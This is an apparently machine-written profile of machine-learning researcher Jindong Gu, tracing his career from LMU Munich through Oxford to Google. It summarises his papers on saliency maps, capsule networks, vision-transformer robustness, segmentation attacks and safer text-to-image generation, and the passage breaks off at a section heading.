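# Jindong Gu: career and research from LMU Munich and Oxford to Google

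## Who is Jindong Gu, and where has he worked?

Jindong Gu is a machine learning researcher at Google and the University of Oxford. He studies how AI models that handle images go wrong and how to find out why. He received his doctorate from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) in 2022, moved to Oxford, and then joined Google while keeping a post at Oxford. The fullest recent account of his position is *Jindong Gu*, a speaker biography from Universidad Católica San Pablo for a summer school in Peru in August 2025. It lists him as a Senior Research Scientist on Google's CAIR team and a Senior Research Fellow at Oxford. At CAIR, he works on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that plan and take actions, such as calling software tools, to finish a task.

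Readers need five terms to follow Gu's career. A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-processing network that applies small learned filters across the whole picture; CNNs were the standard image classifiers when Gu began. Explainability, or interpretability, is how well people can tell why a model gave a particular output. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its input is corrupted, shifted or deliberately altered. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. A multimodal large language model, the subject of many of his later papers, is a language model that also accepts images or other media and answers in text.

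### The doctorate in Munich

Gu's supervisor was Volker Tresp, a professor who leads a machine learning group at LMU. Besides image classifiers, their papers together cover medical scans and federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data.

The start date of Gu's doctorate is uncertain. His undated profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes him as a third-year student also affiliated with Siemens AG. The profile's keywords match a paper he published in 2020 on training small networks to imitate large ones. If the profile dates from that year, he started in 2017 or 2018, which fits with his first paper appearing in December 2018.

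Gu (2022) wrote in the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, that he spent the first part of his doctorate at Siemens Technology, the German engineering company's research unit. He thanked Daniela Oelke for preparing him to start, and Yinchong Yang and Nikou Günnemann for helping him understand his topic. Yang is a co-author of his first paper. A*STAR's *Reliable Visual Perception by Gu Jindong* (2023), a speaker note for a lecture at the Singaporean research agency, lists Siemens together with his internships. The thesis is the better source here because Gu wrote it himself at the time and the Underline profile agrees with it.

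Gu did two internships during his doctorate. Wei Liu offered him one at the AI Lab of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, where he learned from Baoyuan Wu and Yonglong Tian. Han Hu mentored him during the other, at Microsoft Research. Gu did not date either internship, but these researchers' names appear on his papers from between February and June 2021, so he probably did them in 2020 and 2021. With Wu and Tresp, he published an attack on capsule networks, which are image classifiers whose units are vectors that describe parts of objects and vote for the whole. He compared capsule networks with CNNs in a paper with Hu and Tresp, and wrote with Liu and Tian about small models that learn from unlabelled images.

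He also visited Philip Torr's group at Oxford during these years, on a visiting grant from the university, and worked most closely with Hengshuang Zhao and Adel Bibi. His own list of invited talks includes one at Oxford in September 2021 on training models to withstand adversarial examples in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to. In November he and Torr posted their first joint paper, on the same task, with Zhao and Tresp as co-authors. His connection with Oxford therefore dates from autumn 2021 at the latest, well before his doctorate ended.

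His contact with Google is just as old. In November 2021 he gave a talk at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research teams, and posted a paper on the same subject with Yao Qin and Tresp. In his thesis acknowledgements, from the following spring, he looked forward to an internship with Qin at Google Brain. By July 2023, A*STAR described an internship at Google Research as complete. Google Brain was part of Google Research when he wrote the thesis, so these were very likely the same internship.

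Gu submitted the thesis on 18 April 2022 and took the oral examination on 6 July. Tresp was the first examiner, Nuno Vasconcelos the second and Dacheng Tao the third. The degree is a Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jindong Gu*. The thesis analyses three families of image classifier, and six papers form its body. Five of the six have co-authors, but Gu stated in a declaration of authorship that he had conceived the research and done all the implementation and evaluation for each paper.

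### The Oxford post

Torr is Professor of Engineering Science at Oxford and leads the Torr Vision Group, which works on computer vision. According to OxTalks, the university's lecture listing, he became a Turing AI World Leading Research Fellow in 2021, with a project to make deep neural networks more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference.

Gu had done similar work in Munich, and he joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher. San Pablo's biography dates this post to 2023, and A*STAR's note confirms that he held it in July of that year. Neither gives a starting month. The Google internship may account for some of the time between the July 2022 examination and the Oxford job, but Gu finished his thesis before the internship, so the thesis mentions it only as upcoming.

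After 2023, sources give Gu different titles. His undated staff page, University of Oxford's *Jindong Gu*, lists him as a Senior Researcher. Gu gave his title as Senior Research Fellow in *Responsible Generative AI*, a set of slides from February 2025, and San Pablo's biography gives the same title. He may have risen from postdoctoral researcher to a senior post after 2023, with both titles referring to that post, but they could also be successive ranks. All the sources after 2023 that name a rank give a senior one.

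Through 2023, Gu lectured mostly on the robustness of vision systems, several times under the title "Reliable Visual Perception". Since April 2024, he has repeatedly used the title "Responsible Generative AI", his name for work on what generative models should and should not produce.

Gu's ties to Oxford seem to continue. The Torr Vision Group's list of 65 former members does not include him, and he and Torr co-wrote an article on finding camouflaged objects in images that appears in a 2026 journal volume.

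### The Google posts

Gu's posts at Oxford and Google overlapped. Oxford describes him as a member of Torr's group who works partly at Google as a "Faculty Researcher". The slides of February 2025 list him as a "Faculty Scientist" at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Both titles suit an academic who works part-time for a company. Six months later, San Pablo's biography lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at Google, without "faculty" in the title. That may mean Google had become his main employer, though the biography still includes the Oxford fellowship and does not specify how he divides his time.

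No source gives the date he started at Google. A*STAR's note of July 2023 mentions only the internship, and by February 2025 he had a DeepMind title, so the appointment most likely falls between the two. 2024 is the more likely year because by February 2025 he had already co-authored a paper with Google researchers, and such papers usually take months. The Future of Life Institute's profile of him lists his affiliation as "University of Oxford & Google", but it is undated and so doesn't narrow the range.

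At Google, he has worked on at least two teams. According to San Pablo's biography, he was first on the Gemini Safety team at DeepMind, where he worked on the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Gemini is Google's family of such models. He then moved to CAIR, which is not defined in the biography.

CAIR most likely stands for Cloud AI Research, though this is an inference from the initials, the team's work and Gu's co-authors, because Google does not use the abbreviation on the team's page. According to Google Research's *Cloud AI Research*, the team builds agents for professional work such as data science and network management, and also works on agents' long-term memory and safety guardrails. This fits Gu's description of his job. Tomas Pfister, who heads the team according to Google Research's *Tomas Pfister*, co-wrote three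 of Gu's 2025 papers, all about agents or their use of tools. Chen-Yu Lee, a director in the team according to Google Research's *Chen-Yu Lee*, co-wrote two of the three.

The first of the papers with Pfister, however, appeared in February 2025, the same month as the slides in which Gu gave his affiliation as DeepMind. Perhaps he worked with the cloud team before he joined it, or perhaps the affiliation on the slides was out of date.

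The latest dated listing is similarly doubtful. ResponsibleFM (2025), a workshop on socially responsible AI models held in Mexico City on 30 November 2025, listed Gu on its organising committee as "Google DeepMind & Oxford". Taken literally, this puts him back at DeepMind three months after a biography that treated DeepMind as his former team. The August biography deserves more weight, even though it is older, because it separates past from present roles, while the workshop gives only a label, and organisers often copy affiliations from older material. Both sources support that he worked for Google and kept a tie to Oxford in late 2025.

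### Co-authors

The names on his papers show the course of his career more clearly than his job titles do. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed about 115 distinct papers on 15 February 2026, excluding his thesis. The table sorts them by the year each first appears there and counts a preprint and its published version as one paper, even if the title changed.

| First appeared | All papers | With Tresp | With Torr | With both |
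|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 17 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 26 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 35 | 7 | 17 | 5 |
| 2025 to February 2026 | 32 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 115 | 41 | 41 | 14 |

The two mentors' totals happen to be equal on the date of the count, and excluding one paper would break the tie. Tresp's total includes a paper about capsule networks that lists him on its 2020 preprint, but which Gu published alone in 2021.

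Tresp is the only person who co-wrote more than two of Gu's papers in the Munich years. Yang, Liu and Zhiliang Wu, a colleague from Siemens, co-wrote two each. Gu kept working with Tresp after moving to Oxford, though moves after a doctorate often end such partnerships. Ten of their joint papers first appeared in 2023 alone. Several members of Tresp's team whom Gu had thanked in the thesis, including Zhen Han, Hang Li and Gengyuan Zhang, also kept writing with Gu.

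Gu's role changed over the fourteen papers he wrote with both mentors. He is first author on three, the latest from July 2023, and last author on nine, all from November 2023 onwards. In this field, the last author is usually the senior researcher on the project. Shuo Chen co-wrote nine of the fourteen, more than anyone except Gu and the two professors.

Gu also wrote papers without Torr or Tresp during his Oxford years. Between 2022 and 2024, his most frequent co-author besides those two was Xiaojun Jia, with eleven papers, ten of them also with Xiaochun Cao. Most of these papers concern attacks on models or ways to train models to resist them. Torr co-authored only one of the eleven, a survey, and Tresp co-authored none.

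Gu's co-authors from Google form another separate group. Hamid Palangi co-wrote four of the 2025 papers, including the three with Pfister, and neither Tresp nor Torr co-wrote any of the four. These papers are a small part of Gu's output that year. Even after he had a Google title, he published far more with his university collaborators in Munich and Oxford than with this group.

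## What did he find as a doctoral student in Munich?

In his thesis, Gu studied three kinds of image classifier, namely CNNs, capsule networks and vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT splits a picture into patches and uses attention to compute how much each patch should count relative to the others. Gu argued that all three kinds of network recognise objects by different visual features from the ones people use, which makes their decisions hard to explain and allows adversarial examples to fool them. If a network relies on a pattern that people ignore, an explanation of its decision will mean little to them, and an attacker can change the pattern without anyone noticing.

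The thesis gives evidence for only part of this. Adversarial examples suggest that networks and people recognise objects differently, since people barely notice the changes that fool a CNN. But the experiments described below compare networks only with other networks, so they can't show that this difference causes both faults. The link to explainability in particular remains a conjecture.

Work by Yao Qin, Gu's co-author on the ViT study, gives some outside support for the link to robustness. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained ViTs on pictures whose patches they had shuffled or rotated, which breaks up the shape of the object. The ViTs still learned useful features from these pictures, but relying on those features made them less robust.

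### Explaining a CNN's decision

Gu's first paper was about saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. If a picture contains a zebra and an elephant, a good map for "zebra" should mark only the zebra. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp tested whether a popular method, layer-wise relevance propagation, produces such maps.

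The method starts from the score that the network gives to one class and shares it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The usual rule for layers above the first is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight of the connection between them, with negative weights set to zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

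Gu and his co-authors applied this to three CNNs already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made four maps for each picture, one for each of the network's top three classes and one for ten classes drawn at random from its top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

They traced this to the way CNNs switch neurons on and off. A neuron with zero activation gets no relevance, and a max-pooling step, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small region, passes relevance back only to the neuron that supplied that signal. The image alone determines which neurons are active and which supply the strongest signals, whatever class is being explained. The relevance for "zebra" and for "elephant" therefore follows nearly the same paths back to the same pixels.

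Their remedy was to make a second map for a "dual" concept, which for "zebra" is everything that is not a zebra, and subtract it. In one version, they divide the zebra score equally among all the other classes and propagate it back from there. In the other, they reverse the sign of the weights that lead into the zebra output. Either way, they keep only the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

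In a made-up example of the first version, a single-layer network takes three pixels of brightness 1 and has two classes, zebra and elephant. The zebra score is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and because elephant is the only other class, the dual map also distributes 6.

| Pixel | Weight to "zebra" | Zebra map | Weight to "elephant" | Dual map | Difference | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
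| Trunk | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary zebra map marks all three pixels, including the elephant's trunk, while the contrastive map marks only the stripe. In a real CNN the first two maps look much more alike than here, because they share every layer below the last.

The contrastive maps highlighted the right animal in real photographs of zebras with elephants, while the ordinary maps highlighted both. To measure the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, Gu and colleagues first had to write a faster version of the original method, which cut the time per map from 30 seconds to 0.18. They then covered a 9-by-9 square around each map's highest-scoring pixel with average pixel values and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell. A bigger fall means the map highlighted a more important spot.

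| Method | Fall in score, AlexNet | Fall in score, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrastive method clearly improves on the original method on AlexNet, the older and shallower of the two CNNs, but only slightly on VGG16, where guided backpropagation, an earlier method, scores best. Guided backpropagation marks whatever object is in the foreground, regardless of class, so a method can evidently score well on this test without telling classes apart. The same is true of a second test, which checked whether the strongest pixels fell inside a box around the object. The contrastive maps beat the original ones throughout, but guided backpropagation did better still on VGG16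 at some settings. The best evidence for the contrastive method is therefore the pictures with two animals, which the paper shows as examples but does not score.

The subtraction also works for neurons inside the network. For a picture of a toyshop, the original method gave almost the same map for eight neurons in one layer of VGG16, while the contrastive maps linked different neurons to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the spot marked on a neuron's map usually reduced that neuron's activation most. Gu and his co-authors acknowledged that the contrastive maps still look similar for classes that resemble each other.

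### Capsule networks

Two years after it first appeared, the capsule network had a reputation for robustness, and Gu spent much of his doctorate testing it. A neuron in a CNN outputs one number, whereas a capsule's vector carries more: its length expresses how confident the network is that a part or object is present, and its elements describe properties such as rotation. Each low-level capsule $u_i$ multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict each possible whole $j$. This prediction is called a vote:

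$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}$$

The sum $s_j$, shrunk to a length below 1, is the output for class $j$. Dynamic routing sets the weights $c_{ij}$. Each capsule normally starts by dividing its weight equally among the classes. The network adds up the votes, measures how well each agrees with the total for its class, shifts weight towards the votes that agree, and repeats.

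The reputation came largely from one comparison. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a capsule network and a CNN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on AffNIST, in which such digits are rotated, stretched, slanted or shifted (affine transformations). Both networks scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits, but on AffNIST the capsule network scored 79% and the CNN 66%.

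Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, asked whether routing was responsible for the networks' robustness. They removed it and gave every vote the same weight. Accuracy on AffNIST rose to 81.81%. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose only slightly, from 99.41% to 99.54% on MNIST, 92.12% to 92.53% on pictures of clothing, 91.32% to 92.15% on house numbers, and 74.64% to 76.28% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

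They also gave a mathematical reason. The product $c_{ij}W_{ij}$ is itself a matrix, so a network without routing can learn that product during training. This is strictly true only if the routing weights are the same for every picture. Routing computes them afresh for each picture, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the algebra.

Gu and Tresp attributed the original network's limited robustness to its matrices. The network has a separate matrix for each position in the picture, and each matrix learns only from the parts of digits that appear at its position during training. Rotating a digit puts an unfamiliar part there. Using one matrix for all positions fixes this. With that change and no routing, accuracy on AffNIST reached 93.21%.

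A CNN already applies the same filters everywhere, so Gu next asked whether capsules were needed at all. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) pointed out that the CNN in the 2017 comparison was a weak baseline because it lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each feature over the whole picture and so makes its position matter less. They added that step and a plain output layer to the capsule network's two convolutional layers, and got the best result on the benchmark with the fewest parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped training each network in the table at about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits.

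| Network | Parameters | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN from the 2017 comparison | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network with routing | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 million | 81.81% |
| Capsule network, one matrix, no routing | 7.5 million | 93.21% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.11% |

The simple CNN stayed ahead at every filter size they tried, but its lead varied with the size. With 11-by-11 filters instead of 9-by-9, the capsule network with routing reached 86.79% and the CNN fell to 90.58%.

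Gu bases his claim that routing can do harm on an experiment in which he and his colleagues added it back to the one-matrix capsule network. Average accuracy over five runs dropped from 93.55% to 90.07%, a gap larger than the spread between runs. Gu and Tresp had already observed the likely reason. As training goes on, the routing weights drift towards 0 or 1 and the network overfits to the viewpoints in the training pictures, whereas a plain average keeps using all the votes. Routing also blurred the link between single elements of a capsule and single properties of a digit. A score for how neatly the capsule separates out rotation was 0.0325 without routing and 0.0031 with it.

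Routing did help on one task, recognising two digits printed on top of each other, where it raised accuracy from 90.07% to 93.26%. In the 2019 experiments, though, a capsule network without routing had done slightly better on the same kind of task, with 95.49% against 95%, so the effect probably depends on details of the set-up. The simple CNN did badly on overlapping digits because averaging over the whole picture mixes the two together. A different CNN, with large filters and no averaging, beat the capsule network by 97.11% to 95.18%. The title of the 2021 paper is therefore fair only in a limited sense. For each task, Gu and his co-authors could build a CNN that beat the capsule network, but no single CNN did so on every task, and they tested mainly digits and only the dynamic-routing kind of capsule network.

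The last two papers in this part of the thesis are also about capsule networks. In one, Gu replaced routing with an attention step over a graph of object parts, so the attention shows which areas of the picture supported the decision. In the other, he and his co-authors attacked capsule networks through their votes, and the resulting adversarial examples also evaded a detector more often.

Other researchers still saw advantages in capsules after these results. *RobCaps* (2023) credits them with benefits against affine transformations, after tests that included photographs and traffic signs, and *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) describes their advantage in generalisation as well known. Gu's capsule results are at best neutral for his thesis's main argument. He found that capsule networks, whose design was inspired by the human brain, were no more robust than a CNN.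 This does not refute the argument, because a network with a brain-like structure need not learn the features that people use.

### Vision transformers

By 2021, several groups had reported that ViTs were more robust than CNNs when noise or an attack altered the whole picture. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) looked at what happens when only some patches change. They compared DeiT-small, a ViT, with ResNet50, a standard CNN of similar size. They trained both on ImageNet with exactly the same settings because they had found that training techniques alone can change a network's robustness a good deal.

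Each picture had 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For natural corruption, they picked patches at random and applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at the highest severity. For the attack, they replaced a patch with random noise and adjusted its pixels over 10,000 steps to make the correct answer less likely. Among the pictures that both networks had originally classified correctly, they measured the share that each network got wrong after the change, called the fooling rate.

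| Patches changed | ResNet50 fooled | DeiT-small fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160, natural corruption | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| All 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The vision transformer (ViT) handled damaged images better than the convolutional neural network (CNN) did, but it was much more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A single adversarial patch covering about 0.5% of the image fooled the ViT twice as often as it fooled the CNN. A smaller ViT and CNN showed the same pattern.

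Gu and colleagues attributed both results to attention. In each layer, a ViT computes a new description of each patch as a weighted average of all the patches. A blurred or noisy patch tends to get a low weight, so the damage hardly spreads. But an attacker who controls a patch's pixels can raise that patch's weight until it dominates the average.

Their most direct measurement only partly supports this. They mapped which pixels most affected the output, and the most influential pixel fell inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases for the ViT and 0.17% for the CNN. The difference is large, but even for the ViT, that pixel was outside the patch in more than 90% of cases.

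Comparisons with other designs provide better evidence. Mixer, a network that also splits pictures into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.36%, about the same as the CNN. Swin, a transformer that confines attention to small neighbourhoods, was also as robust as CNNs. The weakness therefore seems to come from letting every patch attend to every other, rather than from using patches.

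That diagnosis suggested a simple defence. Attention turns a raw score $Z_{ij}$ for each pair of patches into a weight, and dividing the scores by a "temperature" $T$ greater than 1 evens the weights out:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

The change made it harder for any single patch to dominate. It made the ViT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images. It barely helped Swin, as one would expect if Swin's local attention already prevents the problem.

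The attack was hard to carry out because the attacker needed full access to the network and had to place the patch exactly on the ViT's grid. When the patch was placed at random, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, though the ViT remained more vulnerable than the CNN. A patch made for one picture or network rarely worked on another. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how ViTs process pictures than of the danger to a system in use.

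Later evidence mostly agrees with the study. Fu, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, separately found ViTs weaker than CNNs against an attack on patches, although the ranking depended on how many pixels the attacker changed and how strongly. However, *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) cites a 2021 comparison in which equally trained CNNs and ViTs resisted several attacks about equally well. One of those attacks used patches of texture, so the weakness may not extend to every kind of patch. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), ViTs keep an advantage on pictures unlike their training data, but many early claims about their robustness came from unfair comparisons with smaller CNNs. Adversarial patches remain an open problem for ViTs, and researchers proposed another defence, *STRAP-ViT*, in March 2026.

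## How did his work at Oxford turn to multimodal models?

Gu's talks suggest a sudden turn. In December 2023 he gave his last talk titled "Reliable Visual Perception", and his next, in April 2024, was "Responsible Generative AI". None of the fourteen talks he lists up to December 2023 mentions language or image generation in its title. Twelve of the thirteen from April 2024 to October 2025 have titles about generative, multimodal or foundation models.

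His papers turned to multimodal models earlier and more gradually than his talks. According to dblp, his first two papers on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, appeared in November and December 2022. He wrote both with Tresp, not Torr, and was first author of neither. The turn therefore began with his Munich collaborators, at about the time he moved to Oxford. His first vision-language paper with Torr, on robust prompts, followed in April 2023. The talks probably came later partly because researchers usually lecture on work some time after doing it. He also continued his older work. In November 2023 he lectured in Santa Barbara on an attack on segmentation models, and in the same month he and his co-authors posted two papers on the safety of generative and multimodal models.

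### Attacks on segmentation

The attack in the Santa Barbara lecture dates from July 2022, the month of his doctoral examination. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) attacks models that segment pictures. An attacker has to change only one answer to fool a classifier, but a segmentation model gives an answer for every pixel, and a strong attack has to change most of them.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters a picture in small steps. Each step shifts the pixel values in the direction that increases the model's loss, a measure of its error, and then trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. For a segmentation model, the loss is an average over all pixels. Pixels that the model already gets wrong have the largest losses, so they mostly determine the direction of each step, even though increasing their loss further doesn't help the attack.

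PGD therefore needs many steps against a segmentation model, and a short test makes the model look safer than it is. Gu and his co-authors tested PSPNet, a common segmentation network, after adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network scored 28.79 after 10 steps of PGD, 17.3 after 20, 9.29 after 40 and 3.95 after 100. The score is the mean intersection over union. For each kind of object, this measures the area where prediction and truth overlap as a percentage of the total area they cover, and the score is the average over all kinds.

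SegPGD splits the loss into two parts and changes their weights as the attack proceeds:

$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{HW}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{correct}} L_j \;+\; \frac{\lambda(t)}{HW}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{wrong}} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $HW$ is the number of pixels, $L_j$ is the loss at pixel $j$, and $t$ is the current step out of $T$. In the first step $\lambda$ is 0, so only the correctly labelled pixels count. The weights then move towards each other, and in the last step of a ten-step attack they are 0.55 for correctly labelled pixels and 0.45 for wrongly labelled ones. Ignoring the wrongly labelled pixels throughout works less well, because some of them become correct again when the attack stops counting their loss.

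A more efficient attack should also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, which constantly requires new adversarial examples. The table shows PSPNet's scores on clean images and after a 100-step PGD attack, for both Cityscapes and VOC, a set of everyday photographs.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.64 | 3.37 | 73.98 | 0.27 |
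| PGD, 3 steps | 74.51 | 13.89 | 71.28 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.38 | 14.49 | 71.01 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 74.99 | 16.97 | 69.85 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.45 | 19.23 | 70.21 | 23.13 |

SegPGD is more convincing as a test than as a defence. The rise from 3.95 to 13.04 is by far the largest gain. In the other three comparisons SegPGD added between 0.3 and 2.3 points, and on Cityscapes four more steps of ordinary PGD helped more than switching to SegPGD. An earlier training method, DDCAT, also reached 12.97 on Cityscapes, though only 10.51 on VOC. Gu and colleagues wrote that training with SegPGD gave more robust models than training with PGD under every attack they tried, but in their own VOC results the PGD-trained networks did slightly better against an attack called BIM. Even the best network on Cityscapes lost two-thirds of its score under attack.

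### Corrupted pictures and corrupted questions

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) was the first large vision-language study from his Oxford period. It addressed the same kind of question for a new kind of model, testing how well 11 methods of adapting vision-language models hold up when the input is damaged. Developers rarely train these models from scratch. They usually adapt an existing one to their task, either by updating all its parameters (full fine-tuning) or by training a small addition, such as an "adapter", a pair of thin layers inserted into the network. Gu and Shuo Chen were equal first authors, and Tresp and Torr were co-authors.

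They used four datasets: two with questions about pictures, one with statements to check against pictures, and one with pictures to caption. They damaged the pictures in 96 ways, such as blur, snow and noise at five strengths, and the text in 87 ways, from typing errors to rephrased sentences. They measured relative robustness, the share of its normal performance that a model keeps on damaged input.

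Damaged text reduced accuracy more than damaged pictures did. On one question dataset, a model with a single adapter, which adds only about 4% more parameters, kept 85.76% of its accuracy with the most heavily damaged pictures and 77.64% with the most heavily damaged text. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter but kept only 84.86% and 73.65%. No method was best on every task. On the other question dataset, full fine-tuning kept 89.20% of its accuracy with damaged pictures, compared with 82.49% for the adapter.

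One test replaced each picture with a blank white one. On all three datasets with text, the models kept more than half their performance, so they could evidently answer many of the questions without the picture. This helps explain why damaging the text lowered their performance more than damaging the pictures did.

Chen and colleagues were surprised that more training data tended to lower relative robustness, the share of its accuracy on clean input that a model keeps on damaged input. But more data also raised accuracy on clean input, so a model can keep a smaller share and still do better on damaged input than before. The finding is therefore not a reason to train on less data. The study also covered only two fairly small base models.

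### Steering an image generator from the inside

By late 2023 Gu was also working on image-generating models, where the concern was what a model produces from unaltered input. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) looked inside the model for the source of biased and unsafe images. Hang Li of LMU was first author, and Gu was last and corresponding author.

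A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it over many steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. At each step, a network called a U-Net estimates the noise to remove by compressing the noisy image into a compact description and then expanding it. The activations at the network's narrowest point make up the "h-space". Other researchers had already found that adding a particular vector to these activations changes the picture in a meaningful way, such as by putting a smile on a face.

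It was difficult to find the vector for a concept chosen in advance. Some existing methods found vectors automatically, but a person then had to work out what each one meant, and the chosen concept might not be among them. Others needed a classifier trained on labelled pictures.

Li and his co-authors let the model supply its own examples. To find the direction for "female", they first had it generate 1,000 pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a female face". They added noise to these pictures and asked the same model to remove it, but with the prompt "a photo of a face". They also added a vector $c$, random at first, to the h-space. Then they adjusted $c$, and nothing else, to make the model's noise estimates as accurate as possible:

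$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c} \sum_{x}\sum_{t} \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(x_t^{+},\, t,\, \pi(y^{-}),\, c\right)\right\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $x_t^{+}$ is a picture of a woman with noise added up to step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's estimate of that noise, and $\pi(y^{-})$ is the encoded prompt without the word "female". Because the model stays fixed, the error can fall only if the vector $c$ supplies the information missing from the prompt. After 10,000 updates, $c$ represents "female". The prompts replace human labels, so $c$ captures whatever the model associates with the word, probably including stereotypes.

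To use the vector, they add it to the h-space at every step of generating a new picture:

$$h \leftarrow h + c$$

Scaling the vector up or down changes the picture gradually, and adding several vectors combines their effects. A vector also works on other subjects, so one for "running" that was learned from pictures of dogs also produced pictures of running cats and people.

For fairness, the method picks the "male" or "female" vector with equal probability for each picture. Li and his co-authors tested this on 36 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model. They scored imbalance from 0 (equal numbers) to 1 (a single group). A gender score of 0.68 means that 84% of the pictures, on average, show the more common gender, while a score of 0.17 means about 59% do. The table compares the method with Unified Concept Editing, which corrects the model separately for each profession.

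| Test | Stable Diffusion | Unified Concept Editing | h-space vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The h-space method's main advantage is on prompts such as "a successful doctor", where the added word brings back a bias that the rival method had corrected. The h-space method learned its vectors from the word "person" alone, without a list of professions. Its results varied by profession, however. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.06 for chief executives, but only from 0.64 to 0.36 for secretaries. An automatic classifier labelled the people in each picture, using only two genders and three races.

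To make the generated pictures safer, they learned a vector for the opposite of an unwanted concept. They generated pictures from "a gorgeous person" while telling the model to avoid sexual content, then learned the vector without that instruction, so it came to represent "anti-sexual". They also made an "anti-violence" vector and tested the two together on 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged.

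| Model | Alone | With the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| ESD, retrained to remove nudity | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Safe Latent Diffusion, an older method that steers each step of image generation away from unsafe content, works better than the vectors when each is used alone. The vectors are more useful when added to it, especially for sexual content, where the share of unsafe images fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Picture quality dropped slightly. Li and colleagues left out vectors for vaguer concepts such as "hate" because they improved safety but damaged the pictures more.

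### Checking the prompt first

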